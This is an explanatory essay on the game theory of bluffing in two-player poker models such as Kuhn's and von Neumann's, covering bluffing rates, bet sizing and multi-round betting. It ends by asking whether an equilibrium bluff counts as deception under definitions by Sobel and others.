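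A player can also try to seem weak by playing a strong hand passively. *Bayesian Poker* (2013) calls this "sandbagging" and counts it as a kind of bluffing, because it keeps players with weaker hands in the pot. Sandbagging can't help Alice here, since the hand ends when she checks. When she bets a winning hand, the only reason Bob might think it's weak is that she makes the same bet with some losing hands.

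This works even if they play a single hand. Bob doesn't need to have caught Alice bluffing before, only to know or correctly guess how often she does it. *Bayesian Poker* also takes from von Neumann and Morgenstern a broader account of what bluffing is for, "to create uncertainty" in the opponent's mind, and this fits Basic Endgame better than a false impression does. Bob believes that any given bet has a one-in-three chance of being a bluff, and he is right. (Whether Alice is nevertheless deceiving him depends on how one defines deception.)

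### When Alice can bluff every time

The formula for Alice's bluffing rate can give a number above 1. If she has a winning hand three times in four and the antes and bet are as before, it gives 1.5. The most she can do is bluff with every losing hand, and then only one bet in four is a bluff. Calling is worthwhile for Bob only if at least one bet in three is a bluff. With one in four, a call wins him $4 a quarter of the time and loses him $2 otherwise, so on average it leaves him 50 cents worse off than folding.

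The equilibrium is then in pure strategies. Alice always bets, Bob always folds, and she wins his ante every time. This happens whenever *P* is at least (2*a* + *b*)/(2*a* + 2*b*), which is two-thirds in the example. A bigger bet lowers the threshold, but it always stays above one half.

Alice doesn't need to randomise or hide her plan in this case, because even if Bob knows she will bet whatever she holds, he can't do better than fold. If she were honest, she would average 50 cents a hand. The other 50 cents comes entirely from pots she takes with losing hands. Since Bob never calls, her winning hands earn no more than they would if she were honest.

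Bluffing and mixing are therefore separate. Alice bluffs because Bob can't see her hand. She has to mix only if betting every losing hand would make calling profitable for Bob.

### How much to bet

So far the rules have fixed the size of the bet. If Alice still has a winning hand one time in four and the antes are still $1, other bets give these results:

| Bet | Losing hands she bets | Share of bets that are bluffs | Share of bets Bob calls | Alice's average |
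|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 in 9 | 25% | 67% | −$0.33 |
| $2 | 1 in 6 | 33% | 50% | −$0.25 |
| $6 | 1 in 4 | 43% | 25% | −$0.125 |
| $18 | 3 in 10 | 47% | 10% | −$0.05 |

Bob calls bigger bets less often, but when Alice has a winning hand, she still wins more on average with a bigger bet. His calls add an average of *b* × 2*a*/(2*a* + *b*) to what she would have won anyway, which is 67 cents when she bets $1 and $1.80 when she bets $18. This amount approaches $2, the size of the pot, but never reaches it. A bigger bet also lets her bluff more often, because Bob has to risk more to find out what she has.

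The result can look absurd when the pot is small. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) considers a player who has 1,000,000 to bet into a pot of 1 and is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand. She should bet all of it with every winning hand and nearly every losing one, and her opponent should call about one time in a million. In the competition itself, the machine made a less extreme bet of around 19,000 into a pot of around 1,700.

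Cutler showed that if Alice may choose any bet up to a maximum, then in the mixed case betting less than the maximum is a mistake that Bob can exploit at no risk. Suppose she may bet up to $6 but bets $2. Bob can call with any probability from one half to three-quarters without giving her a reason to prefer the smaller bet. If he calls 60% of the time, her winning hands average $2.20 instead of the $2.50 they would average with a $6 bet, and her bluffs lose an average of $1.40 instead of $1. She should also bet the same amount with both kinds of hand, or Bob may be able to infer her hand from the size of her bet.

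*Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) offers a way to choose among the safe calling rates that Cutler's result leaves Bob. In Ganzfried's example, the pot is $1, Alice is equally likely to have either hand, and she may bet $1 or $2. She should never bet $1, but if she does, Bob can call with any probability from one half to two-thirds in equilibrium. Game theorists often narrow such ranges by asking how a strategy would fare if players made small mistakes. The standard versions of that test, which allow for every possible mistake, rule out none of these probabilities.

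Ganzfried's test assumes that Alice plays as well as she can apart from the mistake Bob has just seen. Under this test, Bob calls 5/9 of the time. Betting $1 then costs Alice about 11 cents on average with either a winning or a losing hand, so Bob profits equally from the mistake either way. Ganzfried accepts that Bob should use anything else he knows about how she plays, which may make a different calling rate better.

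The advice to bet the maximum also assumes that Bob has no information of his own, but in the stud hand he can see his own face-down card. If it is a 4 or a 9, Alice is a little less likely to have one. Ferguson and Ferguson calculate that against a pot-sized bet he should always call with a 4 or a 9, and fold about 61% of the time with anything else. Alice's strategy hardly changes. She should bluff with 4 losing hands in 35, compared with 1 in 9 if Bob had no such clue.

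Giving Bob better information can change the size of Alice's best bet. Suppose Alice has a winning hand half the time, and whenever she has a losing hand, there is a one-in-four chance that Bob finds out for certain. With $1 antes, her best bet is $2, the size of the pot, and it earns her 33 cents a hand on average. A $6 bet earns her nothing on average. A $6 bluff loses so much when Bob knows her hand is a losing one that it is no better than a check, even if he folds whenever he is unsure. He can therefore fold every time he is unsure, and her winning hands earn only his ante.

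The best fixed bet is also the size of the pot in von Neumann's model, where Bob's hand varies as well as Alice's. If Alice bet much more, Bob would call only with very strong hands, which would beat many of the good hands she hoped to win money with.

### Betting in more than one round

Most forms of poker have several rounds of betting, so a player whose first bluff is called may get to bluff again. Suppose Alice bets $2 into the $2 pot as before, and if Bob calls, the pot grows to $6 and she may bet another $6. She still has a winning hand one time in four, and no later card can change that hand.

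Bob repeats his strategy from the game with one bet, calling half the time in each round. Alice opens with a bet on five of every twelve losing hands. If Bob calls, she bets again with two in five of those and gives up on the rest. She now wins an average of 12.5 cents a hand, whereas she lost 25 cents with a single $2 bet. Her losing hands still cost her $1 each on average, but her winning hands bring in $3.50.

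Only part of this improvement comes from having more money to bet. If she bet the same $8 all at once, she would still lose 10 cents a hand. Betting in stages helps because she can give up on a bluff after Bob calls her first bet and lose only $3, instead of the $9 she would lose if he called an $8 bluff. She can therefore start more bluffs, and 15 out of every 27 opening bets are bluffs.

Bob only breaks even by calling every opening bet, even though more than half of them are bluffs. Out of those 27 hands, Alice gives up after his call in nine, and he wins the $4 that was in the pot before each call, $36 in all. In the other 18 she bets $6 more. One in three of those bets is a bluff, so he can do no better than fold and lose the $2 he paid to call, which also adds up to $36.

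If Alice has $8 to bet over two rounds, she does best to bet $2 and then $6. Ferguson and Ferguson prove that with any number of rounds, she should bet the same fraction of the pot each time. In one of their examples, the pot is $20, there are three rounds, and the player with less money has $260. The best bets are then $20, $60 and $180. If Alice has a winning hand one time in four, she should bet 19 of every 24 losing hands in the first round. If Bob calls, she should bet again with 10 of every 19 of those losing hands in the second round. If he calls again, she should make the last bet with 2 of every 5 that remain.

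If Bob called every time, she would carry her bluff through to the last bet with one losing hand in six, the same proportion as with one or two pot-sized bets. The extra rounds add only bluffs that she will abandon at some point if Bob keeps calling. Her chance of having a winning hand affects how often she should start a bluff, but not how often she should continue one.

With more betting rounds, she also needs fewer winning hands to be able to bet every hand at the start. With one pot-sized bet, Bob should always fold if she has a winning hand at least two-thirds of the time. With two bets the threshold falls to four-ninths, and with three it falls to eight twenty-sevenths, or about 30%. Bob may then have to fold to the first bet even though he probably has the better hand, because staying in would expose him to later bets.

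Ferguson and Ferguson also solve an extreme version in which Alice adds money to the pot continuously, and Bob matches it, until one of them stops. With $8 to bet and a winning hand one time in four, she wins 50 cents a hand on average. When she bluffs, she always stops before all the money is in.

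## Which hands to bluff with, and whether chance is needed

In Basic Endgame, Alice's losing hands are all equally bad. She has no reason to bluff with one rather than another, so she leaves the choice to chance. In real poker, weak hands differ in strength. If a player can choose which ones to bluff with by strength alone, she may not need chance.

### Kuhn's three cards

In Kuhn's game, which has three cards and $1 antes, either player can bluff. Alice may check or bet $1. If she bets, Bob folds or calls. If she checks, Bob can check, which leads to a showdown, or bet $1, in which case Alice folds or calls.

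For each card, Alice can bet, check and then call, or check and then fold, so she has 27 pure strategies. Bob needs a reply to a check and a reply to a bet for each card, so he has 64. Kuhn removes plays that never do better than some other play with the same card. Nobody should call with the 1, which always loses, or fold the 3, which always wins. Bob should always bet the 3 after a check, since the bet can only help him. Alice should check the 2. If she bets it, Bob will fold the 1 and call with the 3. If she checks, she loses no more to the 3, and Bob may bluff with the 1. Bob should check the 2 after Alice checks, because she would fold the 1 and call with the 3 if he bet.

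That leaves Alice with eight pure strategies and Bob with four. Both still have to decide how often to bluff with the 1 and how often to call with the 2, and Alice also has to decide how often to bet the 3.

A player who calls with the 2 risks $1 to win $3, so the call breaks even when one bet in four is a bluff. Since Bob always bets the 3 after a check, he should bluff with the 1 one time in three. Alice should also bluff with the 1 a third as often as she bets the 3, but how often she bets the 3 is up to her:

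| Alice bets the 3 | Alice bluffs with the 1 | Alice calls with the 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 1 time in 3 |
| Half the time | 1 time in 6 | Half the time |
| Always | 1 time in 3 | 2 times in 3 |

All these strategies are equally good. If Alice bets the 3, she wins an extra dollar when Bob has the 2 and calls, which he does one time in three. If she checks it, she wins an extra dollar when Bob has the 1 and bluffs, which he also does one time in three. Sandbagging was useless in Basic Endgame, but it works here because Bob can bet after a check. If Alice never bets the 3, she has no strong bets she wants Bob to call, so she doesn't need to bluff.

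Her calling rate with the 2 depends on how often she bets the 3, because that affects what Bob can infer when she checks. If she always bets the 3 and Bob holds the 1, he knows after a check that she has the 2, and he will bluff at every chance unless she calls two times in three. If she never bets the 3, he has to consider that she may hold it when she checks, so she can call with the 2 half as often.

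Bob has only one optimal strategy. He bluffs with the 1 one time in three and calls with the 2 one time in three. Against this, Alice loses an average of $1 when she has the 1 and 33 cents when she has the 2, and wins $1.17 when she has the 3. Overall, she loses an average of about 5.6 cents (1/18 of a dollar) per hand.

Kuhn suggests that Alice is at a disadvantage because she has to act first. Krityakierne, Thanatipanonda and Zeilberger, in *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks*, solve the same three-card game without Bob's bet after a check. Alice still acts first in that version, but she wins an average of 1/18 of a dollar a hand. The right to bet after a check is therefore worth 1/9 of a dollar a hand to Bob, all of it from his bluffs. If he bet only with the 3, Alice could fold the 2 to every bet and lose the same $1 she would have lost at a showdown.

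Kuhn also solved the game for other sizes of bet. If the ante is still $1, the results are:

| Bet | Alice bluffs with the 1 | Bob bluffs with the 1 | Alice's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1 time in 5 | 1 time in 5 | −1.7 cents |
| $1 | Never, or up to 1 time in 3 | 1 time in 3 | −5.6 cents |
| $1.50 | Never | 3 times in 7 | −3.6 cents |
| $2 or more | Never | No need to | 0 |

When the bet is smaller than the ante, Bob calls with the 2 often enough that Alice should always bet the 3. When the bet is larger, she does better to check the 3 and wait for him to bluff. Bob's bluffing rate rises towards one half as the bet approaches $2, and at $2 his bluffs earn nothing. When he holds the 1, Alice is equally likely to have the 2 or the 3. Even if she always folds the 2, a $2 bluff wins him the $2 pot half the time and loses him $2 the other half. With a bet of more than $2, bluffing would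 lose him money.

A bigger bet always helped Alice in Basic Endgame because Bob could never be sure he had the better hand. But in Kuhn's game, a player with the 3 knows he has the better hand, so he never folds.

### Von Neumann's model

In von Neumann's model, each hand is a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher one wins. Suppose the antes are $1 and Alice may bet $2. She bets with hands below some number *l* or above some higher number *h*, and checks with those in between. Bob calls with hands above *c*, which lies between *l* and *h*.

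Ferguson and Ferguson find the three numbers from the hands at which a player is indifferent. The calculation is simplest if the $2 already in the pot is treated as belonging to nobody.

If Bob has a hand of exactly *c*, he beats all of Alice's bluffs and loses to all her value bets. A call wins him $4 against a bluff and loses him $2 against a value bet, so he is indifferent when

4*l* = 2(1 − *h*).

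If Alice has a hand of exactly *l*, a check wins the $2 pot when Bob's hand is lower, which is worth 2*l* on average. A bet wins the pot when he folds and loses $2 when he calls. She is indifferent when

2*l* = 2*c* − 2(1 − *c*).

With a hand of exactly *h*, Alice's decision matters only if Bob would call. A bet then wins her an extra $2 from his hands between *c* and *h*, and loses her an extra $2 to his hands above *h*. These two ranges have to be equally wide:

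*h* − *c* = 1 − *h*.

The third equation puts *h* halfway between *c* and 1, so 1 − *h* is half of 1 − *c*. The first equation then gives *l* = (1 − *c*)/4, and the second gives *l* = 2*c* − 1. Setting these equal gives *c* = 5/9, so *l* = 1/9 and *h* = 7/9. Alice should bet with hands below 1/9 and above 7/9, and Bob should call with hands above 5/9. One bet in three is a bluff, the same share as for a pot-sized bet in Basic Endgame.

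If Alice always checked, she would break even. Against Bob's strategy, her value bets add 8/81 of a dollar to her average profit and her bluffs add 1/81, for a total of 1/9, or about 11 cents a hand. For a bet of *b* dollars, her average profit is *b*/((*b* + 1)(*b* + 4)), and she should bluff with hands below that same number.

### Why the worst hands make the best bluffs

It may seem safer to bluff with a middling hand, which could still win if Bob calls. But Bob calls only with hands above 5/9, so any hand below that loses when he does. A bet with any such hand wins the $2 pot five times in nine and loses $2 four times in nine, for an average of 22 cents. What a check is worth depends on the hand:

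| Alice's hand | Average from checking | Average from betting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $0.04 | $0.22 |
| 0.10 | $0.20 | $0.22 |
| 0.30 | $0.60 | $0.22 |
| 0.50 | $1.00 | $0.22 |

Alice gives up almost nothing by bluffing with a hand of 0.02, but a hand of 0.50 would win half the time if she checked. If she bluffed with hands between 4/9 and 5/9 instead of those below 1/9, she would bluff just as often, but her average profit would fall from 11 cents to just over 1 cent.

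Bob has a similar choice among his middling hands. Any hand between 1/9 and 7/9 breaks even on a call, and he may call with any of them as long as he calls with a third of them on average. Ferguson and Ferguson advise him to choose the best third, because those hands win the most if Alice mistakenly bluffs with middling hands.

The advice is different in Borel's model, where Alice must fold any hand she doesn't bet and so wins nothing with it. With a $2 bet, Bob calls with hands above 1/2, and Alice should bluff with half of her hands below that. If Bob plays correctly, it makes no difference which half. Ferguson and Ferguson recommend those between 1/4 and 1/2, because they can still win if Bob calls too often. Alice loses an average of 25 cents a hand, since she can't reach a showdown for free.

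So the choice of hand depends on what the player would otherwise do with it. Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy show both patterns in *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models*, using extensions of von Neumann's game. In one, Bob may bet after Alice checks, as in Kuhn's game. Both players then bluff with their worst hands, and with pot-sized bets Alice loses 1/12 of a dollar on average. In another, Bob can't bet after a check but may raise if Alice bets. With pot-sized bets and raises, he folds hands below 0.548, raises as a bluff with hands from 0.548 to 0.571, calls with hands from 0.571 to 0.952, and raises with anything better. Here he would fold if he didn't bluff, so he bluffs with the best of the hands he would otherwise fold.

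### Why strong hands need the bluffs

Suppose Alice stops bluffing and bets $2 only with the top fraction *t* of her hands. Bob knows this and needs a one-in-three chance of winning to call, so he calls only with hands in the top two-thirds of that range.

Compared with checking every hand, her bets change the result only when Bob's hand is in the top fraction *t* too. If his hand is lower, he folds a hand that would have lost anyway. Both hands are in the top fraction *t* on a share *t*² of deals. On those deals:

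- One time in three, Bob's hand is in the bottom third of the range, and he folds. He had the better hand in one-sixth of these cases, and each time Alice wins a $2 pot she would have lost. This adds 1/3 × 1/6 × $2, or 1/9 of a dollar.
- Two times in three, he calls. His hand is better two-thirds of the time, so Alice loses an extra $2 twice as often as she wins one. This costs her 2/3 × 2/3 of a dollar, or 4/9.

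Her net loss is 1/3 of a dollar on these deals, or *t*²/3 over all deals. She loses for every *t* above zero, so she would do better never to bet. If she bets only her hands above 7/9, she loses about 1.6 cents a hand. If she also bluffs with hands below 1/9, she wins 11 cents a hand. As in Basic Endgame, the bluffs make Bob call often enough for her strong hands to make money.

### Bluffing by a fixed rule

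Alice's strategy in von Neumann's game is pure. She always bets with a hand of 0.05 and always checks with 0.5. Even if Bob knows her rule, he can't see her hand, so each bet he faces has a one in three chance of being a bluff, just as it would if she rolled dice to decide when to bluff.

The mathematicians Richard Bellman and David Blackwell studied games of this kind in *Some Two-Person Games Involving Bluffing* (1949). In a follow-up, *On Games Involving Bluffing* (1950), they recall their "considerable surprise" at finding two-person poker games in which both players can use pure strategies, since experience suggested that poker required mixing. They explain that chance moves, such as the deal, can replace the players' own randomising. Under mild assumptions, for any mixed strategy in these games there is a pure strategy with results as close to it as one likes. They could not show that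 every such game has an equilibrium in pure strategies.

One way to see how the substitution works is to imagine that a player wants to bet two-fifths of the time with hands around 0.6. She can bet when the sixth decimal place of her number is 0, 1, 2 or 3. That digit has almost no effect on who wins, and Bob can't see it, so it works as well as a die. (Harsanyi's purification uses the same idea.)

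Alice also has a stronger reason to bluff when she follows a fixed rule. In Basic Endgame, betting and checking are equally good for her with every losing hand. In von Neumann's game, they are equally good only with a hand of exactly 1/9 or 7/9, and with any other hand one of them is strictly better against Bob's strategy.

### When the deck is too small

Real decks have a limited number of cards, and the fixed rule may not fit them exactly. Krityakierne and colleagues solve von Neumann's game for decks numbered from 1 upwards, with $1 antes and a $2 bet:

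| Cards in the deck | Alice bets with | Alice's average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The 3 or nothing | 0 |
| 4 | The 4 always, the 1 half the time | 8.3 cents |
| 7 | 1, 6, 7 | 9.5 cents |
| 8 | 1, 7, 8 | 10.7 cents |
| 18 | 1, 2, 15, 16, 17, 18 | 11.1 cents |

The pattern follows from the rule that one pot-sized bet in three should be a bluff. With seven cards, Alice has two cards worth a value bet and one to bluff with, so she can follow a fixed rule. With four cards, she has only one card worth a value bet and needs half a bluff to match it, which she can get only by bluffing with the 1 at random half the time. Decks of five and six cards have no equilibrium in pure strategies either. When the number of cards is a multiple of nine, the deck divides exactly at 1/9, 5/9 and 7/9, and Alice wins 1/9 of a dollar on average, as in von Neumann's game.

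Players in Kuhn's poker game have to mix for the same reason. Each has only one card to bluff with and needs to bluff with it a third as often as they bet with the 3.

### When Alice can choose the size of her bet

Norman (2012) argues in *Bluffing as a Mixed Strategy* that bluffing by a fixed rule depends on von Neumann's restriction to one bet size. He notes that a poker player will sometimes, but not always, make a big bluff with the worst possible hand.

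His first result is that von Neumann's solution no longer works once Alice can choose between two bets. Suppose she can bet $1 or $2. To keep her from switching to the $1 bluff with her weak hands, Bob has to call a $1 bet with at least 16/27 of his hands. With a hand of 7/9, Alice was indifferent between checking and betting $2. At most 6/27 of Bob's hands beat hers, so he calls $1 and loses with at least 10/27 of his hands. She gains at least 4/27 of a dollar by betting $1 instead of checking, so she should change her strategy.

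This rules out a strategy with only one size of bet, but not one with fixed rules. In Borel's game with bets of $1 and $2, Alice can follow a rule given by a formula that Ferguson and Ferguson take from Bellman and Blackwell's work. She folds hands below 1/12, bets $2 with those between 1/12 and 1/6, bets $1 with those between 1/6 and 5/6, and bets $2 with anything higher. She bluffs in both sizes without randomising, because each size has its own set of weak hands.

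The mathematician Donald J. Newman took this idea as far as it goes in *A Model for “Real” Poker* (1959), which allows Alice to bet any amount. She checks hands between 1/7 and 4/7. Above 4/7 she bets more as her hand improves, and for every size of bet there is one hand below 1/7 with which she bets the same amount as a bluff:

| Bet | Strong hand that makes it | Weak hand that makes it | Bob calls above |
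|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.810 | 0.106 | 0.429 |
| $2 | 0.893 | 0.071 | 0.571 |
| $10 | 0.988 | 0.011 | 0.857 |

Alice makes her biggest bluffs with her worst hands. Her average profit is 1/7 of a dollar, up from 1/9 when she can bet only $2. Each bet size narrows her hand to two possibilities, and Ferguson and colleagues warn that a strategy this revealing would do badly if Bob could raise.

Norman's second objection, which he makes most plainly in a later paper, *Sequential Rationality in Continuous No-Limit Poker* (2014), is to Newman's solution. If Alice bets $2, Bob knows that she holds either 25/28 or 1/14. Norman treats these two hands as equally likely. Bob would then win half his calls with any hand in between, and since he needs to win only a third of them, he should always call. Norman therefore has the weak hands mix. A player with 1/14 bets $2 half the time and other amounts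 the rest of the time, so only a third of $2 bets are bluffs. All hands below 1/7 earn the same from every size of bet, so this costs Alice nothing, and her average winnings are still 1/7.

The weak point is the assumption that the two hands are equally likely. The probability of being dealt any exact number is zero, so Bob has to compare small ranges of hands around the two. In *Von Neumann and Newman poker with a flip of hand values*, Bernasconi, Lorenz and Spöhel do this by calculating how quickly the strong hand and the weak hand change as the bet grows. Near $2, a small range of bets covers twice as wide a range of strong hands as of weak ones, so one bet in three is a bluff, as Newman's solution requires. Value bets also outnumber bluffs over wider ranges. In Newman's solution, Alice bets between $1 and $3 for value with about 12.2% of all hands and as a bluff with about 5.6%, so 31%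 of those bets are bluffs.

Newman's fixed rule therefore withstands the objection, and Norman's mixture is another way for Alice to earn the same amount. With a small deck, though, Alice does need to mix again when she can choose her bet size. Krityakierne and colleagues give an example with seven cards and whole-dollar bets of up to $3. Alice bets $1 with the 6 and $3 with the 7, and the 1 is her only card for bluffing at either size. She bets $1 with it a third of the time, bets $3 three-fifths of the time, and checks otherwise. With a bigger deck, she could use a different card for each size of bluff.

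### Games in which weak hands never bluff

Bernasconi and colleagues add luck to von Neumann's game by letting the lower hand win each showdown with a fixed probability, as a weak poker hand may win when later cards improve it. Against a pot-sized bet, Bob needs to win one call in three to break even. If the lower hand wins at least that often, he can call every bet with any hand without loss. Alice then has no reason to bluff, because Bob will call her good hands anyway, so she bets only the better half of her hands.

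At first, adding luck increases Alice's advantage. Her average profit rises from 11 cents when the higher hand always wins to about 17 cents when the lower hand wins one time in three. Luck makes Bob more willing to call, so she needs fewer bluffs to keep him calling. When the lower hand wins more than one time in three, her profit falls, and it reaches zero when each hand wins half the time.

Players can also stop bluffing with weak hands when staying in costs money. In *A Symmetric Continuous Poker Model* (Goldman and Stone, 1960), both players act at the same time. In one version, each antes $1 and then drops out, bets $1 or bets $2. If both drop out, nobody pays. If only one does, he loses his ante. If the bets are equal, the higher hand wins. A player who has bet $1 against $2 may fold or add another dollar.

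The optimal strategy is to drop out with any hand below 1/2. With a hand between 1/2 and 2/3, the player bets $1 with probability 3/5 and $2 with probability 2/5. Above 2/3, he always bets $2. A player who has bet $1 folds against a $2 bet. Betting $2 with a hand just over 1/2 is the closest play to a bluff, since it wins mainly by making the other player drop out or fold.

A player with the lowest possible hand loses 50 cents on average against this strategy whether he drops out, bets $1 or bets $2. A single bluff therefore would not increase his average loss, but a strategy that included such bluffs would bet too often. A player should bet half of his hands, and betting the better half already reaches that share.

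If the smaller bet costs nothing, nobody has a reason to drop out, and Goldman and Stone's game becomes a version of von Neumann's in which both players bet at once. Players then bluff with weak hands again. With a $2 bet, a player bets every hand above 2/3 and each hand below 2/3 one time in four.

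## Whether a bluff is a deception

Bob can know exactly how often Alice bluffs and still fold the better hand. Whether she has then deceived him depends on which definition of deception we use. Economists and philosophers have proposed some under which the same bet is deceptive and others under which it is not.

*Lying and Deception in Games*, by the economist Joel Sobel (2019), gives the fullest set of definitions for games. In its model, a sender knows a fact that a receiver does not. The sender does something the receiver can see, and the receiver forms a belief about the fact and then acts. Anything the receiver sees counts as a message, even if it is not in words. In Basic Endgame, Alice is the sender, the fact is whether she holds a winning or a losing hand, and her two messages are a bet and a check.

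### Why a bet is not a lie

Sobel defines a lie as a message with an accepted meaning that the sender believes to be false. Neither the sender's motive nor the receiver's reaction matters, so an ironic remark is usually a lie. In support, he cites an experiment by the linguists Coleman and Kay. They wrote eight stories, one for each combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. The four stories that readers most often classed as lies were those in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

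A bet has no accepted meaning. Bob can learn something about Alice's hand from her bet, but only because of how she plays, since no convention makes a bet mean "I have the winning hand". A bluff is also not a lie under the traditional philosophical definition, which James Mahon explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). On that definition, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made to someone else with the intention that they believe it. Making a statement requires conventional signs. A nod in answer to a question can therefore be a lie, but an unmarried person who wears a wedding ring is not lying, even if he means to deceive people.

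Suppose Alice adds a lie to her bluff by announcing "I have the winning hand" every time she bets. One announcement in three is then false, and she knows it. But Bob learns nothing from the words beyond what he learned from the bet, so they do not change his beliefs or his play. Sobel gives the example of letters of recommendation that overstate a candidate's abilities. The letters contain lies, but they mislead nobody if every reader discounts the praise correctly.

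### Moving beliefs away from the truth

A message is deceptive, in Sobel's sense, if another message open to the sender would have left the receiver's beliefs nearer the truth. To make "nearer" exact, write μ(*m*) for the receiver's beliefs after the message *m*. Then *m* is deceptive if there is another message *n* for which

μ(*m*) = *p* μ(*n*) + (1 − *p*) *ρ*,

where *p* is less than 1, *ρ* is a set of beliefs that gives the truth no chance at all, and μ(*n*) gives it some chance. In other words, the beliefs after *m* are the beliefs after *n* diluted with pure error.

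In the example with $1 antes, a $2 bet and a winning hand one time in four, Alice bets every winning hand and one losing hand in six. After a bet, Bob gives a losing hand a probability of 1/3. After a check, he gives it a probability of 1, since she never checks a winning hand. Her bluff is therefore deceptive. When she bets a losing hand, Bob's belief puts a weight of *p* = 1/3 on what he would have correctly believed after a check, and a weight of 2/3 on *ρ*, the false certainty that she has the winning hand.

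| | Bets a losing hand | Bets a winning hand | Checks a losing hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability Bob gives to the truth | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Probability after her other choice | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Deceptive in Sobel's sense | Yes | No | No |
| Her result if Bob could see the hand | −$3 | $1 | −$1 |
| Result of her other choice if he could see it | −$1 | $1 | −$3 |

Bob is also unsure what Alice holds when she bets a winning hand, but that bet is not deceptive, because nothing else she could do would leave him better informed. Her only alternative is to check, which would convince him that she had a losing hand.

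One could instead compare Bob's beliefs after the bet with his beliefs before it. In this example the verdict on the bluff would be the same, because the bet lowers the probability he gives to a losing hand from 3/4 to 1/3. Sobel rejects this baseline because a message could then count as deceptive even if the receiver would have believed the same thing after any other message, and because the sender would sometimes be unable to avoid deceiving.

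### Acts that only make sense when the facts are hidden

Sobel calls an act a charade if the sender would have done better with a different act if the receiver had known the facts. The last two rows of the table apply this to Alice. Betting a losing hand is a charade because, if Bob could see her hand, he would call and she would lose $3 instead of the $1 she would lose by checking. Betting a winning hand is not a charade, because if Bob could see her hand, she would win his $1 ante whether she bet or checked.

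A bluff is deliberately non-optimal play only in the sense that the bet would be a mistake if Bob knew the bluffer's hand, which it isn't when he doesn't know it.

A charade need not deceive anyone. In Sobel's example, a worker pays for an education that adds nothing to her productivity. Only able workers find this worth the cost, so an employer who sees the qualification correctly infers that she is able. Her studying is still a charade, because she would have saved her money if he had known her ability from the start.

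A sender can also deceive without a charade, most clearly with words that don't directly affect the sender's payoff. If the receiver already knew the facts, the sender's words would make no difference, so no choice of words could be a mistake.

Sobel defines a bluff as a charade that deceives. Alice's bet with a losing hand meets both conditions. The definition isn't limited to weak hands, and Sobel also applies it to a strong bidder in an auction who bids low to seem weak. Sandbagging in Kuhn's three-card game meets only one of the conditions. Suppose Alice checks the 3 half the time and Bob holds the 2. He puts the probability that she has the 3 at 3/8 after a check and 3/4 after a bet, so the check is deceptive. But if he could see the 3, she would win his $1 ante whether she bet or checked, so the check is not a charade and therefore not a bluff.

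### Who the bluff harms

None of these definitions mentions harm to the receiver. Sobel deals with harm separately and calls a message damaging if another message would have left the receiver better off. He proves that a deceptive message of the strong kind is damaging when none of the receiver's best replies to it would also be a best reply to the alternative message, the one that would have left his beliefs nearer the truth. (With only two possible facts, as in Basic Endgame, every deceptive message is of the strong kind.)

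This result doesn't apply to Alice's bluff because Bob has two best replies to her bet, and one of them, calling, is also the right reply to a losing hand. He folds half the time and loses his $1 ante, and he calls half the time and wins $3. On average he gains $1 from her bluffs, the same as if she had checked those hands. A single bluff therefore doesn't hurt him on average, although her strategy of bluffing costs him 25 cents a hand compared with honest play. He loses that money when he calls her bets on winning hands, which aren't deceptive.

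Some definitions of deception include harm. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 guidelines, which Sobel discusses, a deceptive act must be misleading from a reasonable consumer's viewpoint and have a material effect on that consumer. If we judged each bluff separately by this standard, whether it counted as deception might depend on whether Bob folded.

### Definitions on which the bluff does not deceive

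Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, define deception as inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them to one's own advantage. They add that such false beliefs are incompatible with ordinary equilibrium analysis. They distinguish this from bluffing in poker, where the bluffer exploits a belief that is "imprecise—but not incorrect".

Here, a false belief is one that is wrong given what the receiver knew beforehand and the strategies in use. Bob correctly believes that one in three of Alice's bets is a bluff, so by this definition she has not deceived him when she bluffs. The same is true of every bluff in equilibrium, because each player's beliefs then fit the other's strategy.

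Their own model includes a case that they do count as deception. A financial analyst knows what a share is worth and wants investors to value it more highly. Some investors take the analyst's word literally, and the rest understand the incentive to exaggerate. As a made-up example, suppose the analyst wants the average valuation to be $10 too high, and a quarter of investors are credulous. In equilibrium the analyst adds $40. A share worth $100 gets a forecast of $140. The shrewd investors subtract $40 and value it correctly, and the credulous ones value it at $140, so the average is $110. All the investors hear the same lie, but it deceives only the credulous quarter. Sobel's definition gives the same result here, but the two definitions differ on Alice, who keeps Bob uncertain without leading him into an error.

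The philosophers' definition falls between these two. In the traditional version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a statement, as in Immanuel Kant's example of a man who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. But the definition requires success, so a bluff that the opponent sees through would be at most an attempt to deceive.

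It is hard to apply to Bob because he may not have a false belief. If her bet makes him conclude that she has the winning hand when she doesn't, she has caused him to believe something false. But if Bob plays his equilibrium strategy, he thinks only that there is a one-in-three chance she is bluffing, even when he folds.

Some philosophers widen the definition of deception to include preventing someone from acquiring a true belief. Under this definition the bluff is a deception, because the bet kept Bob from learning the truth, which he would have learned after a check. Mahon's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this confuses ignorance with error. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. Kartik and colleagues rely on much the same distinction when they separate imprecise beliefs from incorrect ones.

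Sobel raises the opposite worry about the traditional definition. If "false belief" covers any belief that is less than certain of the truth, too many acts count as deceptive. Alice's bet with a winning hand would be deceptive because it leaves Bob assigning the truth a probability of only 2/3, even though she can't do anything to make him more confident of it.

### Whether the tactic survives disclosure

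However these disputes about the word are settled, a tactic is a bluff of the kind that game theory recommends if it still works when the opponent knows the strategy and lacks only the private information. It is a concealed deception if it works only because the opponent is wrong about the strategy.

The test is to compare what a player earns with and without the tactic against an opponent who knows her strategy and plays a best response to it. Bluffing passes in the example because bluffing with one losing hand in six cuts Alice's loss from 50 cents a hand to 25, even though her opponent knows her strategy.

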